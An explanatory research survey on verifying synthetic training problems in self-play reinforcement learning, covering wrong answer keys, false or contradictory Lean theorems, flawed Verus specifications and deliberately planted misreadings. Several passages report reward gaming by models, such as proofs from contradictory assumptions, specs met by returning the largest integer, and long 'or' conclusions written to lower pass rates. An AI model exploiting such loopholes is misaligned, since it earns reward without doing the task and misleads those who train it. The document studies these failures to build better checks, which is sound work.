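The proposer's reward doesn't depend on the pass rate, so the proposer gains nothing by writing problems that nobody can solve. It earns reward for a valid formal model, code that reproduces the key, and structure, such as constraints that share variables. But no part of the reward measures whether the story matches the model, so the proposer earns as much for a story that leaves out a constraint as for a faithful one.

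### What "canonically verified" covers

Jiang and colleagues call a problem canonically verified if its formal model passes the first step. The parser must read the model, at least one plan must satisfy all the constraints, and the objective must have a finite optimum that Gurobi can find. This catches contradictory constraints, which leave no valid plan, and some missing constraints, which let the profit grow without limit. When a problem passes, the answer key is almost certainly right for the formal model.

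Gurobi is never given the story, though. Late in training, the proposer wrote one about a startup planning a hackathon with nine categories of project. Each project costs from 2 to 10 units, depending on its category. The startup "has a total of 8 slots available" and wants the cheapest plan that satisfies several rules about the mix of categories. If eight is a maximum, the best plan has three projects and costs 9. If the formal model requires all eight slots to be full, the optimum is 28. Gurobi would verify either model. If the model required full slots, a competent solver that took eight as a maximum would answer 9 and score zero on all eight attempts.

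To keep the story and the model consistent, Jiang and colleagues prompt the proposer to mention every number from the model in the story, and they have the solver reconstruct the model from the story alone. The reconstruction tests consistency much like the check in the SWE-Bench Pro repairs, where a second engineer worked only from the text. But as with the open-book test, only a success is informative, because a failure could mean either that the story doesn't match the model or that the problem is hard.

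Even a successful attempt can be misleading, because the same model writes and reads the stories and may consistently misread its own wording. The 1% tolerance can also hide a mismatch. If the factory can make only whole units, its best profit is 176, which still counts as a match for 177.5.

### No success on more than half of the verified problems

Over 15 rounds of training, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the canonically verified problems. It succeeded one to six times on 32.3% and seven or eight times on the remaining 12.0%. The system dropped every all-fail problem, along with those the solver always solved.

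Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the all-fail problems had a faulty story. If 10% of all verified problems had a faulty story, and no attempt at them matched the key, they would make up 18% of the all-fail problems. If 30% had a faulty story, they would make up 54%.

The benchmark results give some reason to suspect that the stories are flawed. The untrained model solved 68.4% of 1,492 test problems in a single attempt, and the trained model solved 90.3%, so it is surprising that the solver failed all eight attempts on most of its own problems. However, the prompt asked the proposer for problems more challenging than earlier ones, and the untrained model solved only 15.3% of the benchmark's complex linear programs. Comparing a sample of the all-fail stories with their formal models would help show whether the stories are flawed or the problems are just hard.

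Jiang and colleagues removed or simplified several parts of the system and compared average accuracy on the test problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.3% |
| Proposer writes no code, so there is no code to check | 87.1% |
| Proposer's reward is all or nothing | 86.9% |
| No proposer training | 84.3% |
| No store of earlier problems | 83.2% |
| Solver's reward is all or nothing | 79.9% |
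| No solver training | 79.8% |

None of these versions removes the Gurobi check or admits problems that every attempt fails, so the experiments can't show how much either rule contributes. The version without the proposer's code comes closest, but that change removed both a check and practice in writing code.

OPT-Zero gives the solver partial credit. A wrong attempt earns 0.3 if its formal model and code both run, and 0.18 if the model is solvable but the code crashes. Eight wrong attempts can therefore earn different rewards, so GRPO could still train the solver on them. The solver would learn to write working code, but the rewards would provide no evidence about whether the story matches the key.

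### Dropping whatever nobody solves

Many training systems use some version of this rule. A common one is dynamic sampling, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes as drawing extra problems and filtering out those whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. A problem filtered out of one batch can return later. OPT-Zero instead applies the rule before a problem enters its store, so one unlucky set of eight attempts excludes it permanently.

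The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require working out why every attempt at a problem failed. It removes problems with wrong keys that no attempt matched, unanswerable questions and problems that are out of reach, and a proposer can replace them quickly. In OPT-Zero's main run, generating problems and making the first eight attempts at each took 5.2 of roughly 73 hours. The rule also compensates for what Gurobi can't check, since at least one attempt has reached the key from every story the system keeps.

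Among valid problems, the rule discards the hardest ones most often. A sound problem with a pass rate of 5% has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and one with a pass rate of 1% has an 8% chance. A flawed problem whose wrong key the solver matches in one attempt out of eight on average has a 66% chance, so the rule keeps it about twice as often as the sound problem with the 5% pass rate. The discarded valid problems may be useful for training. Of three mixtures that Jiang and colleagues tried, the best drew half of the solver's training problems from those with only one or two successes in eight.

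DeepSeek applied the rule with far more attempts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of its open models, describes synthetic tasks such as planning a three-day trip under conditional budget rules. A model wrote each task with a solution program and a checking program, and revised them until the solution passed the check. DeepSeek then kept only the tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

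After a hundred independent failures, the upper bound on the pass rate is about 3%. Every discarded task had a solution that passed its checker, so the checker wasn't impossible to pass, but the task description could still have omitted something the checker required. The report doesn't include the number of tasks DeepSeek discarded or the reasons the attempts failed.

DeepSeek, by contrast, kept a search question only if the answer key was correct and every agent's answer was wrong. Several differently configured agents answered each question, and a verification agent with access to search checked the key and all their answers. Checking the answers as well as the key helps catch questions with more than one right answer, like "Temptations singer". The verification agent can make mistakes, but it judges the question and the key together, which a program that checks only a formal solution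 can't do.

### Keeping a verified problem and trying again

Once a problem and its answer key are known to be sound, the simplest option is to keep the problem and try it again later. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MagicBeanStalk* on about 1,250 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times. When the unchanged model tried again, it solved 9.5% of them at least once. After it had trained on new problems derived from hard ones, it solved 25.0%. Some of the original failures were therefore due to chance, and training helped the model solve more of the problems, but three quarters remained unsolved.

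It is hard to tell when to retry a problem, because its rewards stay at zero until the model can solve it. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. In failed attempts at problems that the model later solved, its uncertainty was concentrated near the start of the response. A scheduler could use this pattern to choose which problems to retry first.

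Retrying also works only if the solver learns from something else in the meantime. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) notes that reordering the problems does not help when every attempt at every problem in a collection fails.

If the key is wrong, each retry wastes another set of attempts. A system that returns problems to training after their first success would bring this one back once an attempt matched the wrong key, and training would then reward the wrong answer.

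### Giving part of the solution

In POPE, Qu and colleagues give a model the opening of a correct solution, looking for a short one that lets the model succeed at least once. They then train on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The openings helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. With 256 hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, the model solved the hard problems in 2.2% of attempts after ordinary training and in 14.0% after training with openings. Qu and colleagues explain that training tends to improve the model on problems that already earn rewards, which hinders its progress on those that don't.

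Partial solutions can also help before reinforcement learning begins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, showed a model parts of human-written solutions and fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts. Reinforcement learning from there reached higher accuracy on three competition benchmarks. Training directly on the human solutions worked much less well, probably because the model doesn't reason the way people write.

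If the answer key is wrong, POPE would favor an opening that contains the key's error. Suppose the written solution to the 10! problem mistakenly allows two choices for the prime 7 and ends in 60. If the opening stops after the factorization, it is sound, so the solver reaches the correct answer, 30, and is marked wrong. If the opening includes the mistake, the solver reaches 60 and earns a reward, so POPE would select that opening.

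If no opening section of the solution leads to a correct attempt, POPE uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution and keeps the problem in training. But when a solver fails even after seeing most of a solution, someone should check the answer key and the grader.

### Changing the format

Cog-DRIFT, a method by Chen and colleagues, makes a hard problem easier by changing the answer format. The solver first chooses among four answers, then among ten, then fills in a partly hidden answer, and finally answers the original question. A problem moves to the next format when at least half of the attempts succeed. On problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts, that model's success rate rose from zero to 10.1%, and a smaller Llama model reached 8.6%.

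Chen and colleagues started with 8,922 such problems and found that many were incomplete or had wrong answer keys. They tried two filters based on GPT-5.4. The first kept problems that GPT-5.4 judged complete and answerable, without requiring it to solve them. The second kept problems whose answer key matched the majority of three GPT-5.4 answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on each set.

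| Training set | Problems | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,922 | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| Judged answerable | 5,922 | 28.0% | 81.8% |
| Key matches GPT-5.4's majority answer | 958 | 32.2% | 81.6% |

Llama learned more from the 958 problems than from a set nine times as large, while Qwen's score hardly changed. The filter also removed any valid problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve, so the 958 aren't all of the valid ones. But GPT-5.4 judged a third of the original set unanswerable, which is too many to ignore before developing methods for hard problems.

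Multiple choice makes it easy to earn rewards without solving the problem. The Qwen model picked the right answer out of four 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

On a problem with a wrong key, such luck rewards reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. The partly hidden format could mislead the solver even more. If the key to the 10! problem were 60, the solver might see "6_" as a hint and abandon a correct derivation of 30. Chen and colleagues check each reformulated problem with a program, but it only tests whether the options or hints are consistent with the key.

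### Using the problem as a pattern

Lu and colleagues leave the hard problem out of training and use it as a pattern for easier ones, much as some theorem-proving systems write simpler variants of theorems they can't prove. They call a problem a verified hard problem if it is solvable and all eight attempts fail but end normally, without reaching the length limit. The last condition matters because the share of problems in one collection that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6% when they raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

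MagicBeanStalk then works in four steps:

1. Several strong models, the teachers, attempt the problem until one produces a solution that matches the key.
2. A teacher splits the problem into two or three easier ones, and splits those again if necessary. A split counts only if seeing the easier problems solved helps a weaker model with the harder one.
3. A teacher writes new, more difficult versions of the smallest problems and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
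4. The system keeps the new problem if the model in training solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct attempt ends normally.

This produced at least one usable problem from 74.7% of the roughly 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had never solved, compared with 43.8% when a teacher just wrote variants of the original. Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, while training on the existing problems that it solved only some of the time raised it to 67.0.

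The new problems also need checking, because teachers write their answer keys. Three frontier models reviewed 150 of the new mathematics problems. All three rejected the answer to 8% of them, and at least two confirmed the answer to 80%. Lu and colleagues note that a reviewer may also fail to confirm a correct answer because the problem is too hard for it.

Requiring a teacher's solution removes most problems with wrong answer keys before the expensive steps begin, though the teachers' failed attempts still cost money. It also removes every sound problem that no teacher can solve, so the method still drops whatever nobody solves, but with stronger models in place of the solver. Given one attempt at each of 98 hard problems, the best single teacher solved only 59, which is why Lu and colleagues use several. More teachers save more sound problems, but they also make it more likely that one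 will make the same mistake as the key. MagicBeanStalk would then build that mistake into the easier problems and their combinations, and the solver would practise it many times.

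## Theorem proving: trying to refute a statement nobody can prove

In theorem proving, the solver receives a statement and has to write a proof, and a program called a proof checker examines every step. There is no answer key that a proposer or teacher could get wrong. The most common checker in this research is Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that users build a Lean proof out of tactics, small programs that each transform the current goal. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

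In a training loop, the proposer only has to write a statement that Lean can read. The statement may still be false, so every proof attempt fails, or it may be true but not express the intended problem.

### A false theorem about subtraction

Suppose the proposer writes "for every natural number n, n − 1 + 1 = n". This is false in Lean when n is 0, though it looks obvious. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction has to return a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The left side is then 0 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0.

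The value n = 0 shows that the theorem is false. The solver can use it to prove the negation, "there is a natural number n for which n − 1 + 1 is not n", and Lean can check that proof like any other. A thousand failed proof attempts would not show that the theorem is false, because a solver could fail just as often on a true theorem that is very hard to prove. Adding the assumption that n is at least 1 makes the theorem true.

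A question with a numerical answer becomes a theorem when the statement includes the answer. For example, "10! has exactly 60 divisors that are perfect squares" is false, and counting those divisors refutes it. If 60 were instead the separate answer key to a question, all eight attempts would score zero, but that wouldn't prove anything was wrong with the problem. However, if the proposer meant to count only even divisors but wrote that 10! has exactly 30 square divisors, the theorem would be true, and no search for a refutation could reveal that the word "even" was missing.

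### Assumptions that contradict each other

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model translate competition problems into Lean. One translation assumes that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and that tan θ = 2√3. It concludes that θ = 5π/3, even though tan(5π/3) is −√3. The theorem is still provable, because setting z to 1 in z² = −1 gives 1 = −1, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A solver that uses this contradiction can succeed on every attempt without learning anything about tangents, so a perfect success rate can also be a sign of a bad problem.

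To find such cases, Xin and colleagues replace the conclusion with "False", a statement that has no proof unless the assumptions contradict each other. If the model proves it, they discard the theorem. If the model fails, the assumptions may still contradict each other in a way it failed to find.

In another of their examples, the repair replaces one fault with the other. The exercise gives a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), where a, b and c are not zero, and asks for a proof that its determinant D satisfies D² = 154. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c. The first translation assumed that this expression has the same value D for all nonzero a, b and c. That is impossible, so a solver could prove the theorem every time from the contradiction. The correction that Xin and colleagues suggest claims that D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. But when all three are 1, the determinant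 is 13 and its square is 169, so the corrected theorem is false and no solver could prove it. The original exercise probably left out a condition.

### Searching in both directions

Even after filtering, at least 20% of the statements that the model built by Xin and colleagues produced were false. The filtered set has 712,073 statements, so more than 140,000 would be false, and trying to prove those would waste time. Xin and colleagues therefore search for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stop both searches when either succeeds. The successful proofs, including those of negations, become training data.

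The result can depend on how the negation is written. Xin and colleagues write the two goals as proving P and proving "not P" from the same assumptions. Taken literally, this would leave the subtraction example unresolved if n is one of the fixed variables, because the second search would have to prove that n − 1 + 1 differs from n for every n, which is false when n is 1. If the assumptions contradict each other, both searches could succeed.

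AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, first moves all variables and assumptions into the statement, then negates the resulting statement. In the subtraction example, the new goal is to find one n for which the equation fails. A theorem with contradictory assumptions has no counterexample, so this kind of refutation can't expose the contradiction.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from roughly 1 million problems in ordinary language. On each attempt, the system randomly tries either to prove or to disprove the statement. Hubert and colleagues list the sampling weights, which depend on the result and determine how often the statement comes up again.

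| Result | What it establishes | What remains uncertain | Weight in later sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the assumptions are consistent, and whether the statement says what its author meant | 0.001 after 12 proofs in a row |
| Refutation | The statement is false as written | Whether a small change would make it true | 0 |
| Neither | Nothing about whether it is true | Whether it is false, too hard, or impossible to settle | 0.1 after 8 failures |

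New statements and those with mixed results have a weight of 1. A proved theorem can be used for training, preferably after a check for contradictory assumptions, and a refuted statement can be dropped. If neither search succeeds, it is worth keeping the statement at low priority, as AlphaProof does. AlphaProof also raises the search budget for the next attempt by 17% for each recent failure, up to a limit. A few statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory, but these are unlikely to appear among competition problems.

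Half of the attempts try to refute the statement, so eight failures usually mean about four failed attempts to prove it and four to refute it. AlphaProof learns only from the successful searches.

### When a mistranslation is still useful

Translating a problem into Lean often changes its meaning. Lean experts judged AlphaProof's translator correct on 60% of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 64% of 50 from the Putnam, an American university competition. They judged it correct on only 33.3% of the IMO combinatorics problems. Even human experts failed to formalize one combinatorics problem from the 2024 IMO on the first day.

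Hubert and colleagues accept these errors in training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute. If the statement is false, a proof of its negation is still correct, whereas a wrong answer key would train a solver to give wrong answers. Mistranslation matters much more when the goal is to solve the original problem.

To improve the translator, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to one written by an expert. This tests the translation's meaning directly, but it requires an expert's version of the problem, and AlphaProof may fail only because the equivalence is hard to prove.

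### How much a failed refutation shows

Neither team reports how many statements in total were proved, refuted and left open. Xin and colleagues report 8 million statements with proofs but don't separate the original statements from the negations. Hubert and colleagues plot the three shares over the course of training. The share that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily, leaving "only a fraction" undecided.

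They do give exact refutation rates for three problems from the 2024 IMO. These problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

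An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements are false, and the solver proves 500 of the 800 true ones. That leaves 500 unproved statements, 40% of them false. If a search refutes 98% of the false ones, only 4 of the remaining 304 statements are false, or about 1%, so a statement that survives the search is very probably true but hard. If it refutes 7%, 186 of the remaining 486 are false, or 38%, so surviving the search is little evidence that a statement is true. A system would have to measure its refutation rate on false statements of similar difficulty to know which case applies.

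A long run of failed proofs doesn't show that a statement is false, either. On miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test theorems, DeepSeek-Prover proved 46.3% within 64 attempts per theorem and 50.0% within 65,536, so a thousand times as many attempts added only nine theorems. Some of the 122 still unproved were probably flawed, since Hubert and colleagues found theorems in miniF2F that were false or had contradictory assumptions. But after they corrected the benchmark, AlphaProof proved all but one of the test theorems (99.6%). Unless the corrections were very extensive, most of those 122 theorems were sound but too hard for DeepSeek-Prover.

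### Learning to find counterexamples

Software can search for counterexamples without a language model. Lean has a tool called *plausible* for this, and Isabelle, another proof checker, has *nitpick*. Such tools often rely on random testing, which would probably find n = 0 very quickly. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models for the task instead, pointing out that these tools have more trouble with complicated mathematical objects.

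For training problems, they took theorems with known proofs and removed one assumption from each. For example, removing "n is at least 1" from the repaired subtraction theorem restores the false one. Any counterexample must violate the removed assumption, which narrows the search, in this case to n = 0. The model earns partial credit for proving that something violates the removed assumption, even if it can't complete the refutation.

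This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. Not all of them have a counterexample, because a theorem may remain true without an assumption that its known proof used. Across three kinds of test, the trained model's single-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest existing model's. A model trained this way could make the search for refutations more effective, though Li and colleagues did not test it inside a loop that generates its own theorems.

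### Easier theorems for unsolved targets

Refutation doesn't help with true theorems that the solver can't prove. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses these by having a proposer write an easier, related theorem for each unsolved target.

They first had to remove false targets from a collection of machine-translated theorems. A strong prover made eight attempts at each theorem and eight at its negation, and they dropped every theorem whose negation it proved at least once. They also dropped the easy theorems and drew 5,000 of the rest at random. GPT-5 mini then judged 1,677 of these (34%) to be unprovable, which left 3,323 targets. GPT-5 mini may have been wrong about some, but eight attempts at a refutation seem to miss many false theorems. They also told GPT-5 mini to count a theorem with contradictory assumptions as solvable, so this step would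 not remove those.

Each round of training then works as follows:

1. For every unsolved target, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A judge, called the Guide, scores each new theorem from 0 to 8. It gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 if no assumption is redundant. A very complex conclusion reduces the whole score to 0.
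4. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The reward is 0 if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the round.

The proposer, solver and Guide all start from the same model with 7 billion parameters, and the Guide stays fixed during the loop. The system doesn't try to refute the new theorems, so a false one receives no reward, and neither does a true one that is too hard to prove.

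When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Such a conclusion is true if any one of its claims is true. The solver has to find one it can prove, which probably lowers its pass rate without teaching it anything useful. Eventually more than 80% of the new theorems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. Because the solver proved many of these theorems, neither Lean nor a search for refutations would have filtered them out.

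The version without the Guide gave the solver more provable theorems to train on, but it solved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in such estimates, about 1.1 points, although the full system was ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to matter more, since a version that had no Guide and didn't show the proposer these targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

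Ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of the targets, despite about 1,200 attempts at each. The full system proved almost 10% of these, but it had generated twice as many proofs in total. Ordinary training might also have proved some of them if it had generated as many. The rest remain unproved, and some are probably false statements that the earlier checks missed.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the Guide with a measurement in an experiment on the same 3,323 targets. The proposer gets a higher reward when training on its new theorem would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a verified proof of an existing target. This avoids relying on a model to rate usefulness, but the measurement requires a target that the solver has already proved.

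### Programs with formal specifications

Checked proofs can also show that a program meets its specification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs in Rust, using the checker Verus. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs the program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program, along with hints for proving it correct. If Verus accepts the result, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, which is a much stronger guarantee than passing a few tests.

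The guarantee doesn't cover the specification itself. One of Wilf and colleagues' examples asks for the largest element of a list of integers. It requires that the list is not empty, that no element is greater than the result, and that some element equals the result. Without the first condition, the problem is impossible for an empty list, because there is no element to equal the result. If the last condition is left out, any number at least as large as every element is accepted.

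| Specification | What the solver can do |
|---|---|
| All three conditions | Write a program that finds the largest element |
| Without "the list is not empty" | Nothing that returns a result, because an empty list has no element to match |
| Without "some element equals the result" | Always return the largest integer the computer can store |

In the second row's case, every attempt would fail, while in the third row's case, every attempt could succeed with a useless program. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is permitted, so any program would pass.

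Before the solver starts, Wilf and colleagues screen each specification by attaching a placeholder program that Verus accepts without checking. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The rest contained errors that made a solution impossible, and attempting them anyway would have required 2.1 times as much computation. Verus never compares the placeholder with the conditions, so the screen can't show that a specification is logically consistent, although Wilf and colleagues write that it does. Both defective versions in the table would pass. Refuting the one in the second row requires finding a permitted input, such as the empty list, for which no output is acceptable.

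Verus can also reject a correct program when the solver's hints are not enough for Verus to complete the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore train only on accepted programs, because penalizing rejected ones, as a method like GRPO would, could penalize correct work. With this training, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of one set of problems on a single attempt, compared with 31.8% when they trained it on all its programs without checking them.

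If all ten attempts at a specification fail, the system labels it "IMPOSSIBLE", whether the specification is contradictory, the program is too hard to write or the hints were too weak. It then shows the proposer three examples from each of four difficulty classes and asks for equal numbers of new problems in each, so a quarter of the requests are for more "impossible" problems. Some of these may turn out to be solvable. The system keeps the others for later rounds, so a specification that no program can meet uses up ten more attempts each round.

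## Answer keys from executed code, and solvers that share a false belief

Verus can't check whether a specification matches what was intended, and running a program doesn't check this for the program either. In Absolute Zero, the answer key is the output of the proposer's own program. The system rejects programs that raise an error, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

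These checks matter even when every key comes from execution. Without them, Pu and colleagues' loop collapsed when it rewarded agreement, and it collapsed in the same way when it rewarded only answers that matched the executed output. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, the display of decimals or random settings inside Python.

When the solver has to predict a program's output, the program is the whole problem, so a repeatable output is correct by definition. When the solver sees a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output, any such input is correct. In the remaining type of task, the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description in words, and has to write a program that also reproduces the outputs for other inputs. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the description, so it may say "at most" where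 the proposer's program uses "less than". The proposer's program still runs without an error, and a solver that follows the description can fail every time.

Training on these three types of task, with no outside problems, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The proposer gets zero reward for a task that no attempt solves, but Absolute Zero still stores the task if it is valid, whereas OPT-Zero drops it. *More* (2026) describes a later system that also gives such tasks zero reward and keeps them.

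### One list, two readings

Chauhan and colleagues studied what happens when a model misreads the descriptions it writes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "fewer than n" and to count from zero when looking for "the k-th smallest" value. For example, the list 12, 5, 9, 3, 7 is 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 in order, so its 2nd smallest value is 5, but a model that counts from zero would pick 7.

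| Question | Correct answer | Misread answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many values are at most 7? | 3 | 2, because 7 itself doesn't count |
| What is the 2nd smallest value? | 5 | 7, because 3 is number 0 and 5 is number 1 |

After this fine-tuning, the model misread nearly every counting question like the second one. For "at most", a strongly trained version gave the misread answer in 92% of samples, and a weakly trained version did so in 75%.

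The training loop started from these models. In each round, the model received 3,000 requests for tasks, some about the two phrases. Each task had a one-sentence description, a program meant to implement it, and a list and number to run it on. The solver saw everything except the program and made eight attempts. As before, only tasks with one to seven successes supplied training examples, and the updated model wrote the tasks for the next round.

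The experiment compared two sources for the answer key. The first was the output of the proposer's own program. The second was the output of a separate program, which Python ran on the same list. The original model, from before the misreadings were planted, wrote this program from the same description. A control version of the experiment left out tasks about the two phrases.

For the question about the 2nd smallest value, the key and the solver can combine in four ways.

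| Program behind the key | Solver | Key | All eight attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from zero | Counts from zero | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Counts from zero | Counts from one | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Counts from one | Counts from zero | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Counts from one | Counts from one | 5 | 5 | 8 |

As with the 10! problem, a wrong key and a misconception give the same eight zeros. Eight successes are just as ambiguous, because the proposer and solver may have made the same mistake.

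### Keys that repeat the misreading

Chauhan and colleagues found that the proposer's programs repeated the "at most" misreading on all 1,302 tasks they checked, across three rounds from different runs. They consider this little more than a check of their own set-up, since the fine-tuning had included programs with the same error. The table shows the effect on training, measured after three rounds as the share of correct answers to test questions in which the limit appears in the list.

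| Run | Before the loop | Proposer's own program | Original model's program | No tasks about the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong misreading, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| Strong misreading, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weak misreading, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weak misreading, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

Only the original model's keys helped, and they helped in all four runs. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the two runs with the strong misreading ended at 58% and 28% even though they started from the same model and differed only in random choices.

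When the answer keys come from the proposer, the solver can earn full marks on a task whose description and key disagree. A better solver would fail that task, so all eight attempts could start scoring zero after the solver had learned what "at most" means.

Models also copy their own errors into tests when nobody has planted those errors deliberately. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming exercises. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as its faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the exercise. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25% when written in a fresh one. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their tests didn't close the gap. Some of the tests from fresh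 conversations may have missed faults because they used inputs on which the fault made no difference.

A similar problem arises in established software. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) covers 145 changes to three scientific and data-analysis projects. It reports that 8% to 17% of the tests that models generated from the code required faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed a fault.

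### Correct keys that no attempt matches

The counting error hardly changed even when the keys were right. In the first round of one run with strong misreadings, Chauhan and colleagues could check 428 counting tasks, and the original model's program gave the correct key on 395. The pass band admitted only one counting task, so it excluded at least 394 sound problems with correct keys, almost certainly because all eight attempts at each had failed.

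On the other 33 tasks, the original model had also counted from zero, so their keys were wrong. These keys matched the solver's usual answer, so the solver would nearly always pass. Within this group, the usual reading of the results was almost exactly backwards, because the solver tended to fail every attempt when the key was correct and pass when it was wrong.

The following table shows the tasks admitted over six rounds of that run, along with the progress on "at most".

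| Round | "At most" tasks admitted | Correct answers on "at most" after the round | Counting tasks admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3% | 1 |
| 2 | 38 | 16% | 3 |
| 3 | 76 | 58% | 14 |
| 4 | 114 | 66% | 15 |
| 5 | 83 | 83% | 12 |
| 6 | 31 | 88% | 28 |

The solver occasionally answered an "at most" question correctly, which let a few of these tasks into training. Training on them made correct answers more common, which let in more tasks. The number of admitted tasks fell again near the end, probably in part because the solver had begun to answer some of them correctly every time. On counting questions, the solver succeeded too rarely to start this process. Six rounds reduced its misread answers only from 100% to 96%, and 4 of the 73 admitted counting tasks had the misread answer as their key.

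The "at most" tasks also show that total failures can include both flawed and sound problems. In the first round, about 12% of the original model's programs for these tasks crashed because they treated the numbers in the list as objects with a price. Since no attempt could match a crash, roughly one in eight of the all-fail "at most" problems had an unusable key. The rest were sound, but the solver misread them.

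The counting error did become less common in one later run. It still accounted for 90% of answers after four rounds, compared with 98% in a run that had started identically, but fell to 61% after five. Only eight counting tasks had entered training when the decline began, two of them with wrong keys. Once it was under way, the band admitted 42 counting tasks in one round and 133 in the next. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why the error declined in this run but not in the other. A long series of zeros therefore did not mean that the solver would keep failing these problems, but the counts of admitted tasks didn't predict when it would start to improve either.

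Natural errors were easier to correct when the solver made them only some of the time. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. Before any errors were planted, the base model rounded 54.5 to 55 and made similar errors on 61% of samples. The solver saw the program on these tasks, so the executed output was the right answer key. In the first round of one run, 33 of the 60 tasks that exposed the rounding error fell inside the pass band. After three rounds, the error rate was 4% in both runs.

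More attempts, a hint or a demonstration by another model might produce the first successes on the counting tasks, though the experiment tested none of these. A different training rule could also weaken the error. Absolute Zero compares each of the solver's attempts with the average for that type of task instead of with other attempts at the same problem. A failed attempt can therefore have a negative advantage even if all the others failed too. Training with this rule would make the answer 7 less likely, but it wouldn't identify 5 as the right answer.

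### Trusting agreement over the key

The attempts agree because the solver misreads the question the same way each time, before it calculates anything. Once it has taken "2nd smallest" to mean position 2 counted from zero, it can sort the list and look up that position correctly and still reach 7 every time, even though the randomly chosen words differ between attempts.

A rule that replaced the key whenever nearly all attempts agreed on another answer would change the key from 5 to 7. In the first round of the run described above, it would have overwritten almost all of the 395 correct counting keys. The next attempts would then match the new keys, so the problems would look solved.

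The relabelling method of Yang and colleagues requires growing agreement among the solver's answers, so it would probably leave these keys unchanged. Agreement has more room to grow when the misreading is weak. The proposer's own keys matched the solver's usual answer on "at most" tasks, so training on them shows what can happen when that answer becomes the key. In the two runs with the weak misreading, the share of misread answers rose from 75% to 83% and 88%. In the runs with the strong misreading, it fell from about 92% to 81%, but the solver gave other wrong answers instead.

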